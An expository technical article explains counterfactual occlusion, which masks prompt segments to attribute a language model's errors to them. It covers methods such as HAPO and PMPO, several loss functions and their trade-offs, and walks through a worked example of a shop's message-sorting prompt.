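# Attributing a language model's errors to parts of its prompt by masking them

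## Prompts, errors and the idea of removing a part

Counterfactual occlusion is a method for estimating which parts of a prompt contribute to a language model's errors. A program collects the examples that the model got wrong and masks one part of the prompt by replacing it with a placeholder, text meant to carry no information. It reruns the model on those examples, records how the error changes, then restores the part and masks the next one. If the model makes fewer errors with a part masked, that part is a candidate for editing. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Prompt itself*, built the method into HAPO (Hierarchical Attribution Prompt Optimization), a system that improves prompts without a human editor. The procedure is older than prompting. In the 2010s, researchers in image recognition, text classification and statistics were already removing parts of an input to see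 how the output changed.

### What a prompt contains

A language model is a program that continues a given text, called the prompt. The prompt may be a single question typed into a chat window, but in a product, developers write most of it beforehand and software adds the user's message or a document at run time. The model therefore receives the same instructions thousands of times with different inputs.

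Prompts written for software have recognisable parts. Mao, He and Chen (2025), in *From Prompts to Templates*, sorted the contents of 2,163 prompt templates from open-source projects into seven kinds. A statement of the task appeared in 86.7% of the templates, background context in 56.2%, output formats in 39.7%, constraints in 35.7%, roles such as "You are a music recommendation system" in 28.4%, step-by-step workflows in 27.5% and worked examples in 19.9%. These shares are approximate because a language model did the sorting, and 86% of its labels were correct in a hand-checked sample.

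A segment is any part of a prompt that an analyst treats as one unit, such as an instruction, an example or a format rule. The analyst chooses where to divide the prompt, and the divisions need not correspond to anything inside the model. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) describe three ways to divide a prompt in *ProCut*, a study from LinkedIn. The prompt's owners can label the blocks by hand, a program can split the text at sentence or paragraph boundaries, or a language model can propose the divisions.

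Production prompts tend to grow. Xu and colleagues write that teams working on large industrial systems keep adding instructions, examples and rules of thumb to make a prompt more robust and cover more cases, so it often reaches thousands of tokens (pieces of text, often a word or part of one). Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting in the Wild*, found a similar pattern in 243 code repositories, where 30.1% of prompt edits added a component and only 8.8% removed one. Developers mentioned the prompt change in 21.9% of the accompanying commit messages (programmers' notes on a change), so whoever inherits a prompt often cannot find out why a sentence is in it. Some additions contradict earlier text. One prompt required chapters of "a meaningful length and not short" and later said "Keep it short!" The researchers confirmed only 15 such inconsistencies among 1,262 changed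 prompts, but they manually reviewed only the cases that a language model had flagged.

The prompts that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models have grown similarly. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) compared 12 dated releases of the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede anything a user types) for the Claude Sonnet line and found an average net gain of 362 words per release. But according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, the company recently shortened its coding agent's prompt for the Fable 5 generation because, in the words of staff member Tariq Shihipar, examples "tend to constrain" these models. If he is right, a segment that helped one model can hold back its successor, and a prompt needs checking again whenever the model changes.

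When a long prompt yields a wrong answer, developers have to work out which part to examine. Liang, Yang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 50 developers for *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts*. Of the respondents, 88% said they frequently needed to know which part of a prompt might be causing a behaviour, and 85% said a tool for this would be helpful. The researchers also interviewed and observed developers, who mostly reread the prompt or recalled it from memory, and guessed.

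### How a model produces an answer

Given a prompt, the model scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. It converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. Each step depends on all the text so far, so removing a sentence near the top of a prompt can change an answer hundreds of tokens later.

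Temperature is a setting that controls how strongly the draw favours the leading candidates. If token *i* has score *z<sub>i</sub>* and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If three candidate tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at a temperature of 1 are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The first token's probability rises to 87% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 51% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the top-scoring token's probability approaches 100%, and software always picks that token when the temperature is set to 0.

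Chen and colleagues ran their models at a temperature of 1.0, where the same prompt and question can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. This variation matters for any method that compares two runs. Xu and colleagues set the temperature to 0 to make outputs more stable.

### Loss and attribution

Loss is a number that measures how far an output falls short of the desired one. The simplest version, 0–1 loss, is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. A finer version is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. This loss is 0.11 if the probability was 90%, 0.69 if it was 50%, and 2.30 if it was 10%. It can show that a mistake is becoming more likely before the model makes one, but calculating it requires access to the probabilities, and many commercial services return only text.

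A single loss concerns a single example. To judge a prompt, one averages over many. In the notation of Chen and colleagues, with *N* examples, each consisting of an input *x<sub>i</sub>* and a desired output *y<sub>i</sub>*\*, the average loss of a prompt *p* is

$$J(p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f(p, x_i),\, y_i^*\big)$$

where *f(p, x<sub>i</sub>)* is the model's response and *L* is the loss. The best prompt is the one with the lowest expected loss. With 0–1 loss, *J* is simply the error rate.

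Attribution means assigning an outcome to parts of the input, usually by giving each part a number. The outcome can be the model's answer or its loss, and the answer can change while the loss stays the same. Suppose the correct label for a message is "delivery" and the model answers "billing". If masking a segment changes the answer to "other", the segment affected the answer, but the 0–1 loss is still 1. Attributing the answer would give that segment a large score, while attributing the loss would give it zero. HAPO attributes the loss, which suits a system meant to reduce errors.

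### Removal before prompts

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, tested whether an image classifier recognised the object in a photograph or merely its surroundings. They slid a grey square across the picture and, at each position, recorded the probability that the network gave to the correct class. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network's top prediction became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest internal response they examined was to the lettering, but covering the wheel had the largest effect on the classification. Occlusion therefore shows which parts of an image the output depends on, and these can differ from the parts that produce the strongest responses inside the network.

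Three years later, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) applied the idea to words in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*. They trained networks to judge the sentiment of film reviews, erased one word at a time and measured the relative change in the loss on the correct label. Most of the paper concerns words whose removal raises the loss, but it also lists words with negative scores, whose removal lowers it, as a form of error analysis. The most negative score for their best network, −0.90, belonged to "revelatory" in a review that called a film "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams". Erasing the word cut the loss by 90%. The reviewer had disliked the film, and the praise for one actress had misled the network.

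The score located the text that triggered the network's mistake, but nobody would conclude that the reviewer should have chosen another word. With a prompt, the developer usually cannot change the model but can change the text, and so can treat a negative score as a suggestion about what to edit.

Statisticians arrived at a related measure for tables of data. Lei and colleagues, in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016), a paper that reached a journal in 2018, proposed leave-one-covariate-out, a covariate being one of the variables from which a model predicts. To test whether a building's age matters for predicting its price, one fits a model with all the variables, fits a second without age, and compares their errors on a new building:

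$$\Delta_j = \big|Y - \hat\mu_{(-j)}(X)\big| - \big|Y - \hat\mu(X)\big|$$

Here *Y* is the true price, *X* is the building's data, *μ̂* is the full model and *μ̂*<sub>(−*j*)</sub> is the model fitted without variable *j*. A positive value means the prediction got worse without the variable. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) generalizes the measure to any loss function, as the expected loss without the variable minus the expected loss with it. Prompt occlusion subtracts in the same order.

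Masking part of a prompt involves no refitting, though. When Lei and colleagues remove a variable, they fit a second model to the remaining ones, and if the date of the last renovation carries much of the same information as age, that model can learn to use it instead. A language model keeps the same weights when part of its prompt is masked, so it is not retrained to compensate. Xu and colleagues cite the statistical work as the source of their leave-one-out scores for prompt segments, but the two procedures answer somewhat different questions, since refitting shows whether the information is replaceable and masking shows what an already trained model does without it.

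Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, classify removal-based explanation methods by three choices: how to remove a part, which behaviour of the model to explain, and how to summarise each part's influence. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020), a companion paper, counts 26 existing methods that fit this scheme. HAPO replaces a segment with neutral text, measures the loss on failed examples, and averages the change for one segment at a time. The neutral text may itself affect the loss because it is still part of the prompt, just as a grey square covering part of a picture is still part of the picture.

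Covert and colleagues connect removing a part to what psychologists call subtractive counterfactual reasoning, in which people explain an event by imagining the situation without one element.

Another advantage of removing parts of a prompt is that it requires only the ability to run the model, which is all that a customer of a commercial model normally has. Computing derivatives, which measure how fast the output changes as the input is nudged, requires access to the model's internals. Li and colleagues also objected that this method treats the model's decision as a simple weighted sum of the inputs.

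### Why a program needs to know which segment to edit

Automatic prompt optimization replaces the developer's trial and error with a program. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a simple version. The program runs a starting prompt on training examples and collects the ones the model answers wrongly. It gives the prompt and these failures to a language model, which proposes several revised prompts. It then tests the revisions on a separate validation set, keeps the best one and repeats the process, for at most three rounds. The final score comes from a third set of examples that were not used to choose the prompt. Other systems differ mainly in where their proposals and feedback come from. Some search through deletions and reorderings of phrases. According to the survey of the field in *REprompt* (2026), others use human preferences or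 a language model's comparisons of outputs.

In the plain version, the model that writes the revisions sees the whole prompt and a set of failures, with nothing to connect them. *SEPO* (2026), which describes a step-by-step prompt optimizer, says that such whole-prompt rewriters lack "local failure addresses". Without them, there are more possible edits to test. HAPO can replace, insert, delete, reorder or refine, so a prompt of 20 segments gives 100 combinations of segment and edit, and trying any of them means running the new prompt on a set of test examples. HAPO considers only the four segments with the highest scores, which leaves 20 combinations.

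The other consequence is that a rewrite can break examples the old prompt handled correctly. Chen and colleagues call this prompt drift and measure it as the share of those examples that the new prompt gets wrong. A rewrite that fixes ten failures but breaks twelve successes makes the prompt worse, and a program that checks only the failures will not detect this. Editing only one segment leaves the other instructions unchanged, although the model may still respond to them differently. *From Monolithic to Modular* (2026), which edits weak segments and preserves strong ones, reports its clearest gains on tasks with strict output conventions or multi-part instructions. It presents reduced interference between edits as a hypothesis consistent with those gains, which is fair because better scores alone do not establish why an optimizer works.

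Optimizers can also make prompts longer. Xu and colleagues found that TextGrad, which revises prompts using a language model's written criticism, added roughly 500 tokens per round. An optimizer that can only add instructions after a failure will never identify an existing instruction that caused it.

### A prompt with four segments

An online shop that sorts its customers' messages might use this prompt:

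| Segment | Text |
|---|---|
| Role | You sort customer messages for an online shop. |
| Rule | If a message mentions a refund, label it "billing". |
| Example | The message "My parcel arrived broken" has the label "delivery". |
| Output format | Answer with one word: billing, delivery or other. |

The shop's software adds each new message to the end of the prompt. The rule works for most messages about refunds, but one customer writes, "Thanks for the refund, but my other parcel never came." The desired label is "delivery", and a model that applies the rule literally answers "billing", which gives a 0–1 loss of 1. If the rule is masked, the model still has the role, the example and the list of labels, and may well answer "delivery". If the output format is masked instead, the model might reply with a whole sentence about the missing parcel, which the shop's software could not file.

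## How the occlusion score is computed

Chen and colleagues express HAPO's routine of masking, rerunning and averaging as a formula, the fourth equation of their paper. Their version also carries over part of each segment's score from earlier rounds. Without that, the score of segment *k* is

$$s_k = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(x,\,y^*)\in E}\Big[L\big(f(p\setminus u_k,\,x),\,y^*\big) - L\big(f(p,\,x),\,y^*\big)\Big]$$

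Here *E* is the set of examples that the model got wrong with the current full prompt, and |*E*| is the number of examples in it. *u<sub>k</sub>* is segment *k*, and *p* ∖ *u<sub>k</sub>* is the prompt with that segment masked. The term in brackets is the loss with the segment masked minus the loss with the full prompt, and the segment's occlusion score is the average of this difference over *E*. A negative score means that the model's average loss on *E* was lower with the segment masked.

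### Dividing the prompt

HAPO first uses rules to cut the prompt at section headers, list items, delimiters and discourse markers (linking words such as "however" or "next"). A language model with fixed weights then merges fragments that are too short and splits run-on clauses.

The model's pass is useful because punctuation is a poor guide to meaning. The output format in the shop's prompt is "Answer with one word: billing, delivery or other." If a rule cut this sentence at the colon, masking the first half would leave only a list of labels, and masking the second half would leave an instruction to answer with one word but no labels to choose from. Merging the halves gives the whole instruction a single score. Segments can also be too large. If a paragraph contains two rules and only one misleads the model, a single score for the paragraph cannot show which.

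HAPO divides the prompt into segments again in every round, because the previous round may have changed the text. Scores carried over from earlier rounds depend on matching each reworded segment to its predecessor, but Chen and colleagues do not explain how the program does this.

Other optimizers divide the prompt differently. In *PMPO*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) ask a language model to mark up to five passages that could be removed without making the rest incoherent. Only the marked passages are scored, so a fault in the text between them goes unmeasured. *From Monolithic to Modular* uses the same four segments for every prompt: role, context, tasks and output format. This keeps computation low, but one bad rule among ten good ones would be grouped with them under "tasks", and the paper lists the small fixed set as a limitation. In *Adaptive Prompt Structure Factorization*, by Liu,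 Wang and colleagues (2026), a model invents segments for each task and writes their text. This gives clean boundaries, but it suits a new prompt better than one that a company has been adding to for years.

### From failed examples to a score

Chen and colleagues draw a random 3% sample from each branch (one kind of task) of a benchmark and use the same sample throughout the optimization. For example, BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, has 23 branches and, by Zhao and colleagues' count, 6,511 questions. A 3% sample therefore averages eight or nine questions per branch, and a model that answers 70% of them correctly has an error set of only two or three questions.

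Suppose the shop tests its prompt on 20 messages and the model mislabels 5. Call the role A, the refund rule B, the example C and the output format D. With 0–1 (right-or-wrong) loss, masking the segments one at a time gives these results on the 5 errors:

| Masked segment | Errors repaired | Average loss, masked | Average loss, full prompt | Occlusion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (role) | 0 of 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
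| B (refund rule) | 3 of 5 | 0.4 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| C (example) | 1 of 5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| D (output format) | 0 of 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The column for the full prompt contains only ones, and it always will. An example enters the error set because the model got it wrong, so its stored loss is 1 by definition. With the segment masked, the loss is either still 1, a difference of 0, or it is 0, a difference of −1. If masking segment *k* repairs *r<sub>k</sub>* errors, then

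$$s_k = \frac{|E| - r_k}{|E|} - 1 = -\frac{r_k}{|E|}$$

The repair rate, *r<sub>k</sub>*/|*E*|, is the share of the error set that the model gets right once the segment is masked. So with right-or-wrong loss and stored results for the full prompt, every score equals minus the repair rate and lies between −1 and 0.

A score of 0 is therefore ambiguous, because masking a segment cannot add errors to examples the model already gets wrong. The role and the output format could both score 0 even if the role has no influence on the labels and the output format is essential to them. The scores are also coarse. An error set of three examples allows only four values (0, −1/3, −2/3 and −1), so some segments in a ten-segment prompt must tie.

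### From scores to edits

HAPO applies its five editing operations to the four highest-scoring segments, producing 20 candidate edits. Chen and colleagues name the operations but don't define them. Replacing a segment presumably differs from refining it only in degree.

To choose among them, HAPO measures how much each edit raises accuracy on a development set, a group of examples reserved for comparing prompts. At a temperature of 1.0, one trial is weak evidence, but repeating every trial many times would be expensive. HAPO handles this with an upper-confidence-bound rule, a standard method for dividing a limited number of trials among options of unknown value. At step *t*, it tries the edit *a* with the largest value of

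$$\hat\mu_a + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{\max(1, n_a)}}$$

where *μ̂<sub>a</sub>* is the edit's average gain in accuracy so far, *n<sub>a</sub>* is the number of times the program has tried it, and *c* sets how much weight uncertainty gets. The second term shrinks as trials accumulate, so the rule favours edits that have done well and edits that have had few chances.

For example, at step 20 one edit might have gained 5 percentage points in its only trial, while another has averaged a gain of 8 points over five trials. If *c* is 0.1, their values are about 0.22 and 0.16, and the program tries the less tested edit next. If *c* is 0.01, the values are about 0.07 and 0.09, and it chooses the edit with the better average. Chen and colleagues do not report the value of *c* they used.

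Under the rule, the program first tries every edit once, then discards those that brought no gain. The paper's text allows up to 100 steps, but the pseudocode shows only one trial per round. The average run lasted 6.71 rounds, too few to try 20 candidates even once at that rate, so the trials presumably form a loop inside each round. The location of the chosen edit, with reasons and suggestions, then goes into a meta-prompt (a prompt about how to write prompts), which the model uses to write the next version. HAPO stops after 20 rounds, after three rounds in a row without a gain above 0.5%, or when the new prompt breaks too many examples that the old one handled (the limit is 10%).

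*HERO* (Lu, Ossowski and colleagues, 2026) uses a related rule to choose between whole revised prompts for generating code. It runs the old and new prompts on the same examples and scores each example +1 if the revision fixed it, −1 if the revision broke it and 0 if nothing changed. The average score is the net number of fixes per example. HERO bases its allowance for uncertainty on the estimated standard error of that average, so the allowance depends on how much the scores vary between examples, whereas HAPO's depends only on the number of trials. To replace the current prompt, a revision must also beat it by a minimum margin.

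### Which end of the ranking holds the suspects

Taking the highest scores can exclude the segments whose masking repairs the most errors. Suppose the shop's prompt had two more segments, E on the tone of the reply and F on opening hours, and that masking either of them repaired no errors. The scores for A to F would be 0, −0.6, −0.2, 0, 0 and 0, and the four highest would belong to A, D, E and F. The program would then compare 20 edits, none of which changed the refund rule, although masking that rule repaired three of the five errors.

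This follows from Chen and colleagues' published equation and text if the loss only measures whether an answer is right or wrong (the example they give) and the program reuses the stored results for the full prompt. Their code may well do something else. They plainly intend to edit the weak parts of a prompt, since one of the two components of their meta-prompt is called "Prioritizing Weak Elements". The program might sort from the lowest score up, sort by the score's absolute value, or subtract in the opposite order. Any of these would put B first and C second in the example.

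The ranking's direction also doesn't matter for prompts with four segments or fewer, because all of them go on to the next step. Some of the paper's prompts are about that short. For example, in its second round, HAPO wrote a one-sentence prompt with three instructions for a date-reasoning task. The problem, if the code has it, would show up in longer prompts, where choosing the right segment saves the most work.

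A graded loss would also allow positive scores on the error set, because masking a useful segment can make a wrong answer worse. The highest scores would then mark segments that were helping with the failed examples, instead of an arbitrary selection from those whose masking repaired nothing. An optimizer could have reasons to work on these influential segments, but a segment that causes errors would still be at the bottom of the list. Ranking by absolute value and ranking from the lowest score up, which agree under right-or-wrong loss, would no longer agree, because absolute value doesn't distinguish a segment that prevents mistakes from one that causes them.

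If the program reran the full prompt instead of reusing its stored results, scores could rise above zero, but the ordering problem would remain. At a temperature of 1.0, the model might get two of the five errors right on a second attempt with nothing masked. The average loss with the full prompt would then be 0.6, and the scores of A, B, C and D would be 0.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. Each score rises by 0.4, so the order stays the same. Only a separate rerun for each segment could change the order, and any change would be due to chance. HAPO also takes account of gains from past edits to a segment, which can move it up the list, but only from the second round on, because the first round has no past edits.

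Zhao and colleagues use the same subtraction, masked minus full, but avoid the ambiguity by explaining that a positive score marks a helpful segment, a negative score a harmful or redundant one, and a score near zero one that hardly matters. Their program passes this analysis to the model that rewrites the prompt, and it doesn't first narrow the segments to a fixed number. They also average over the whole dataset instead of the errors alone.

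### Failures alone or the whole dataset

Masking the refund rule repaired three messages in the example, but it would also affect the 15 messages that the model had labelled correctly, many of which may be ordinary refund requests. Suppose the model now gets 6 of these wrong. With the full prompt, it made 5 errors in 20 messages, a loss of 0.25. With the rule masked, it makes 2 of the old errors and 6 new ones, a loss of 0.40. Masking the rule raises the loss by 0.15, so the rule helps overall, even though it has the worst score of any segment on the error set.

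In general, if masking a segment repairs *r* examples and breaks *g* others in a dataset of *N*, its score over the whole dataset is

$$\Delta = \frac{g - r}{N}$$

An errors-only score leaves out *g* because the error set contains no correct answers that masking could break. This makes the score a worse guide to a segment's overall value as the prompt improves. If the model gets 25% of examples wrong and masking repairs 60% of those, masking does more harm than good once it breaks over 20% of the correct answers. If the model gets only 5% wrong and the repair rate is the same, that threshold falls to about 3%.

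The same arithmetic applies to revisions of a whole prompt. In *StraGo*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) used medical exam questions to test APO, an optimizer that revises a prompt by criticising its failures. GPT-4 answered 77.83% of the questions correctly with the original prompt. The revised prompt repaired 90 errors, over a third of the total, but broke 95 correct answers, about a tenth, for a net loss of five. Their own optimizer, which analyses successes as well as failures, repaired 70 errors and broke 41 correct answers.

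Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, counted the items that revised prompts repaired and broke across nine combinations of benchmark and model. On 49 questions about hearsay in American law, a revised prompt for GPT-4o-mini repaired 8 and broke 9, although it had raised accuracy by 12 percentage points on the examples used to select it. On an instruction-following test, a revised prompt for GPT-4.1 Mini repaired 12 items and broke 2.

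Looking only at successes distorts the result in the opposite direction. In *HIPO*, Qi, Chai and colleagues (2026) called a question easy if a model answered it correctly with a plain prompt, and then tried prompts from two optimizers. Accuracy on the easy questions fell, by 15% in one antonym-naming task. But it had started at 100% because they chose questions the model had already answered correctly, so it could only fall or stay the same, just as the loss on an error set can only fall or stay at 1. Some of the decline may have nothing to do with the prompts.

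A whole-dataset score can also hide a fault. The refund rule scores +0.15 over the 20 messages, so a developer who relied on that number would leave the rule unchanged. But the rule is badly worded because it applies to everyone who mentions a refund. If it applied only to customers who ask for one, the model might repair the three errors and keep the six correct answers. The errors-only score identifies the rule as worth rewriting, while the whole-dataset score shows that deleting it would lower accuracy. Reporting both counts, three answers repaired and six broken, preserves both findings.

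Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, found a segment of this sort in a prompt that an optimizer had written for logic puzzles about who is lying. The right answer to these puzzles is occasionally "unknown". The team removed each of the prompt's eight sections in turn and ran the rest on the full test set five times. The section that made a difference told the model that these puzzles always have definite answers. This false statement raised accuracy by discouraging the model from answering "unknown", which it had been doing far too often. An errors-only score could well single out the section, because the remaining errors would include puzzles whose true answer is "unknown", but deleting it would lower accuracy. Optimizers that saw the correct answers usually wrote milder advice, such as trying several approaches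 before giving up, but the model often followed it incompletely and scored lower.

HAPO has a partial safeguard because it judges edits by accuracy on the development set, which includes examples the model already gets right. If deleting the refund rule broke six answers there and repaired three, accuracy would fall and HAPO would discard the edit. The errors-only score is therefore used only to choose which segments to try editing. This is reasonable as long as the segments come from the right end of the ranking, because testing on the development set can rule out a bad edit but can't identify a segment that the score missed.

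### What the scores cost

Each score needs one extra run of the model per error. With *K* segments, the program makes *K* × |*E*| masked runs in addition to the initial run over all *N* examples. For the shop, that is 4 × 5 = 20 masked runs on top of the first 20. Scoring the whole dataset would take 4 × 20 = 80 masked runs. The ratio of 20 to 80 is the error rate, so scoring only the errors saves the most runs for prompts that already work well. For those prompts, however, an errors-only score is also least informative about the harm of removing a segment.

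Chen and colleagues report an average of 2,080 model calls per branch, or 310 per round, but don't break the number down. Most of these calls may go to testing edits. If the development set has eight questions, trying 20 edits once each takes 160 runs, whereas masking each of ten segments on three errors takes 30. Masking can take more runs than testing edits when the prompt is long and there are many errors. With 40 segments and 50 errors, it takes 2,000 runs per round.

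Computing scores over a whole dataset costs more. Melcer and colleagues tested each of their eight sections by removing it and by keeping only that section, which took about 16 million input tokens and 19 million output tokens. At the prices they quote for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this cost about $330 for one prompt.

A language model can also read the evidence and name the segment at fault, which takes one or two calls instead of dozens. *From Monolithic to Modular* gives a model the five best and five worst examples and has it identify the weak segments. Qi and colleagues have the model report which words in a prompt most influence its own reasoning. The model might also detect a pattern, such as the word "refund" appearing in all the failed messages. But its answer is a judgment about the cause, made without checking whether removing the segment removes the errors.

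In Liu and colleagues' method, a model reads the failures, picks a segment, and writes four new versions of it while the rest of the prompt stays fixed. The program tests each version on all 50 validation examples and accepts the best one if it gets at least one more right than the current prompt. This takes 200 runs per segment, but it measures the effect of an actual edit and needs no placeholder. An occlusion score only compares the prompt with and without a segment, so it can miss a segment that helps but would help more if rewritten.

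### Details that Chen and colleagues leave open

Anyone reproducing HAPO's scores would have to decide several details themselves. Chen and colleagues submitted the paper on 6 January 2026 and promised to release a working prototype, but gave no address for it. They do not say which model refines the segmentation, how many examples the development set contains, how the program breaks ties, or whether it reruns the full prompt instead of reusing the stored results. The pseudocode also updates the scores before collecting the error set they are supposed to come from. This is probably a slip, but taken literally it would leave the first round with no errors to score.

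The largest gap in Chen and colleagues' description is the placeholder that replaces a masked segment. They write only that they mask the segment with a "neutral arm", and elsewhere in the paper "arm" means a candidate edit. The phrase could refer to an empty string, a row of dots or a sentence that gives no instruction. Zhao and colleagues replace the missing text with a literal mask marker. In the shop's prompt, an empty string would leave no trace of the refund rule, while a marker would show the model that something was missing between the role and the example. The model might respond differently to each, so the rule's score could depend on the placeholder.

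## What the choice of loss does to the score

Chen and colleagues are hardly more specific about the loss than about the placeholder. Their formula takes "a surrogate loss (e.g., 0–1 loss)", meaning a measurable stand-in for the loss one cares about. The shop cares about the delays and annoyed customers that a misfiled message causes, but nobody can observe these for a masked prompt that no customer will ever use. The program has to compute a number from the model's output alone, which is text. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, call a function that does this a scalarizer. They scored the parts of the same inputs with several scalarizers and got different rankings, so this choice can change which segment gets the blame.

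### Four surrogate losses

The 0–1 loss compares the model's answer with the reference answer, the desired output stored with each example, so it depends on what counts as a match. Zhao and colleagues use a checking prompt that accepts "A", "(A)" and "A." as the same answer. A strict comparison would reject two of the three, and a segment that affected only punctuation could then get a large score.

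Token-level cross-entropy doesn't need a generated answer. The program places the reference answer after the prompt and reads the probability that the model gives to each of its tokens, given the ones before. For a reference answer *y* with tokens *y*<sub>1</sub>, *y*<sub>2</sub> and so on, the loss is

$$L_{\text{CE}}(x, y, p) = -\sum_{i=1}^{|y|} \log P(y_i \mid y_{<i},\, x,\, p)$$

If the answer is a single token, this is just the negative logarithm of its probability.

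A third option is the gap between the wrong answer's score and the right answer's score. For single-token answers at a temperature of 1, it equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

$$G = z_{\text{wrong}} - z_{\text{right}} = \log\frac{p_{\text{wrong}}}{p_{\text{right}}}$$

The gap is positive when the wrong answer is ahead.

Finally, a second model can grade the response. Chen and colleagues did this in their final evaluation, where DeepSeek-V3 compared each response with the reference answer and gave it up to 100 points for its "steps and results". The loss would be 100 minus the score.

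### What right-or-wrong loss discards

Suppose the shop's model mislabels four messages, and masking a segment changes the probabilities of the right label and the most probable wrong label as shown below. The model always picks the most probable label (greedy decoding).

| Effect of masking | Right label | Wrong label | Change in 0–1 loss | Change in cross-entropy | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
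| Right label catches up | 0.05 → 0.45 | 0.90 → 0.50 | 0 | −2.20 | −2.79 |
| Right label overtakes | 0.45 → 0.52 | 0.50 → 0.43 | −1 | −0.14 | −0.30 |
| Both labels gain | 0.05 → 0.08 | 0.50 → 0.90 | 0 | −0.47 | +0.12 |
| Both labels lose | 0.05 → 0.025 | 0.90 → 0.45 | 0 | +0.69 | 0 |

In one case, masking a segment raises the right label's probability enough to remove nearly all of the wrong label's lead. The wrong label still leads by 0.50 to 0.45, so the 0–1 loss doesn't change, but cross-entropy falls by about 2.2. A developer who looked only at the 0–1 score of zero would overlook a segment well worth editing.

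Cross-entropy has the opposite problem. Raising the right label's probability from 0.45 to 0.52 corrects the answer but lowers cross-entropy by only 0.14, so in an average over the error set, the message whose answer is still wrong counts about fifteen times as much as the one whose answer masking corrected. Raising the probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 lowers cross-entropy by 4.6, though the right label is still very unlikely.

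If the right label and the leading wrong label both gain probability from a third, cross-entropy improves even if the wrong label's lead grows. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, found a similar problem in multiple-choice tests, where accuracy depends on the probability of the right choice relative to a few specific wrong ones, not on its probability alone. On one science test, the log-probability of the right choice correlated strongly (above 0.75) with training compute for about 90% of the questions. When they rescaled the probabilities to cover only the listed choices, that share fell to 40%, and scoring each answer as right or wrong reduced it further. They compared models rather than prompts, but masking a segment also shifts probability among the wrong answers.

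Sampling recovers some of the information that greedy decoding discards. At HAPO's temperature of 1.0, the model would give the correct label in 5% of runs before masking and 45% after, so the expected 0–1 loss falls by 0.40. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) points out that the probability of the reference answer is the expected success rate. A program that can read this probability therefore doesn't have to estimate it from repeated runs. This works for labels but not for long texts, because the model is very unlikely to reproduce a long reference exactly. If it gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 95%, the chance of reproducing them all is 0.6%.

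### How PMPO uses cross-entropy

Zhao and colleagues built their optimizer, PMPO (Probabilistic Metric Prompt Optimization), around cross-entropy. With a mask token in place of *s<sub>j</sub>*, one of the up to five segments that the language model marked, the prompt becomes

$$P^{-j} = \{s_1, \dots, s_{j-1},\ \text{MASK},\ s_{j+1}, \dots, s_m\}$$

PMPO calculates the average cross-entropy over a batch of examples with this prompt and subtracts the average with the full prompt:

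$$\Delta L_j = L_{\text{batch}}(P^{-j}) - L_{\text{batch}}(P), \qquad L_{\text{batch}}(P) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_{\text{CE}}(x_i, y_i, P)$$

As before, a positive difference means the segment is helpful, and a negative difference means it is harmful or redundant. However, Zhao and colleagues give no numerical cutoff for deciding that a segment has almost no effect.

Next, PMPO selects the three examples with the highest loss. For each, the model receives the task description, the current prompt, the example and the masking results, and writes four new prompts. Of these 12 candidates and the current prompt, the one with the lowest average loss goes into the next round, for up to 20 rounds. Since the reference answers already exist, the model doesn't have to generate text, and scoring a prompt takes one pass per example. A full optimization on up to 50 training examples took about 20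 minutes on a single Nvidia H800 processor.

Some tasks, such as answering open-ended requests, have no single right answer. For these, PMPO uses pairs of responses, one preferred (*y*<sup>+</sup>) and one rejected (*y*<sup>−</sup>), and a preference loss:

$$L_{\text{pref}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\log P(y^+ \mid x, p) - \log P(y^- \mid x, p)\big]\Big)$$

Here σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*u*</sup>), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a scaling factor that Zhao and colleagues set to 1. With that setting the formula simplifies to

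$$L_{\text{pref}} = -\log\frac{P(y^+ \mid x, p)}{P(y^+ \mid x, p) + P(y^- \mid x, p)}$$

The preference loss is 0.69 when the two responses are equally probable and 0.29 when the preferred one is three times as probable as the other. If masking makes both half as probable, the loss stays the same. This loss is a smoothed version of the gap, applied to whole responses. The published masking formula uses cross-entropy, but the same subtraction would work with the preference loss.

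### Why cross-entropy can mislead

Cross-entropy scores a fixed text, which may not be what the model would have written. If the shop masks the output format instruction, the model may start with "This message is about" instead of a label. Both labels become less probable as the first word, and cross-entropy rises by 0.69 (the table's last row), even if the sentence ends up giving the same label as before. The rise reflects a change of format, which matters to the shop's software but doesn't explain why the model confuses billing with delivery.

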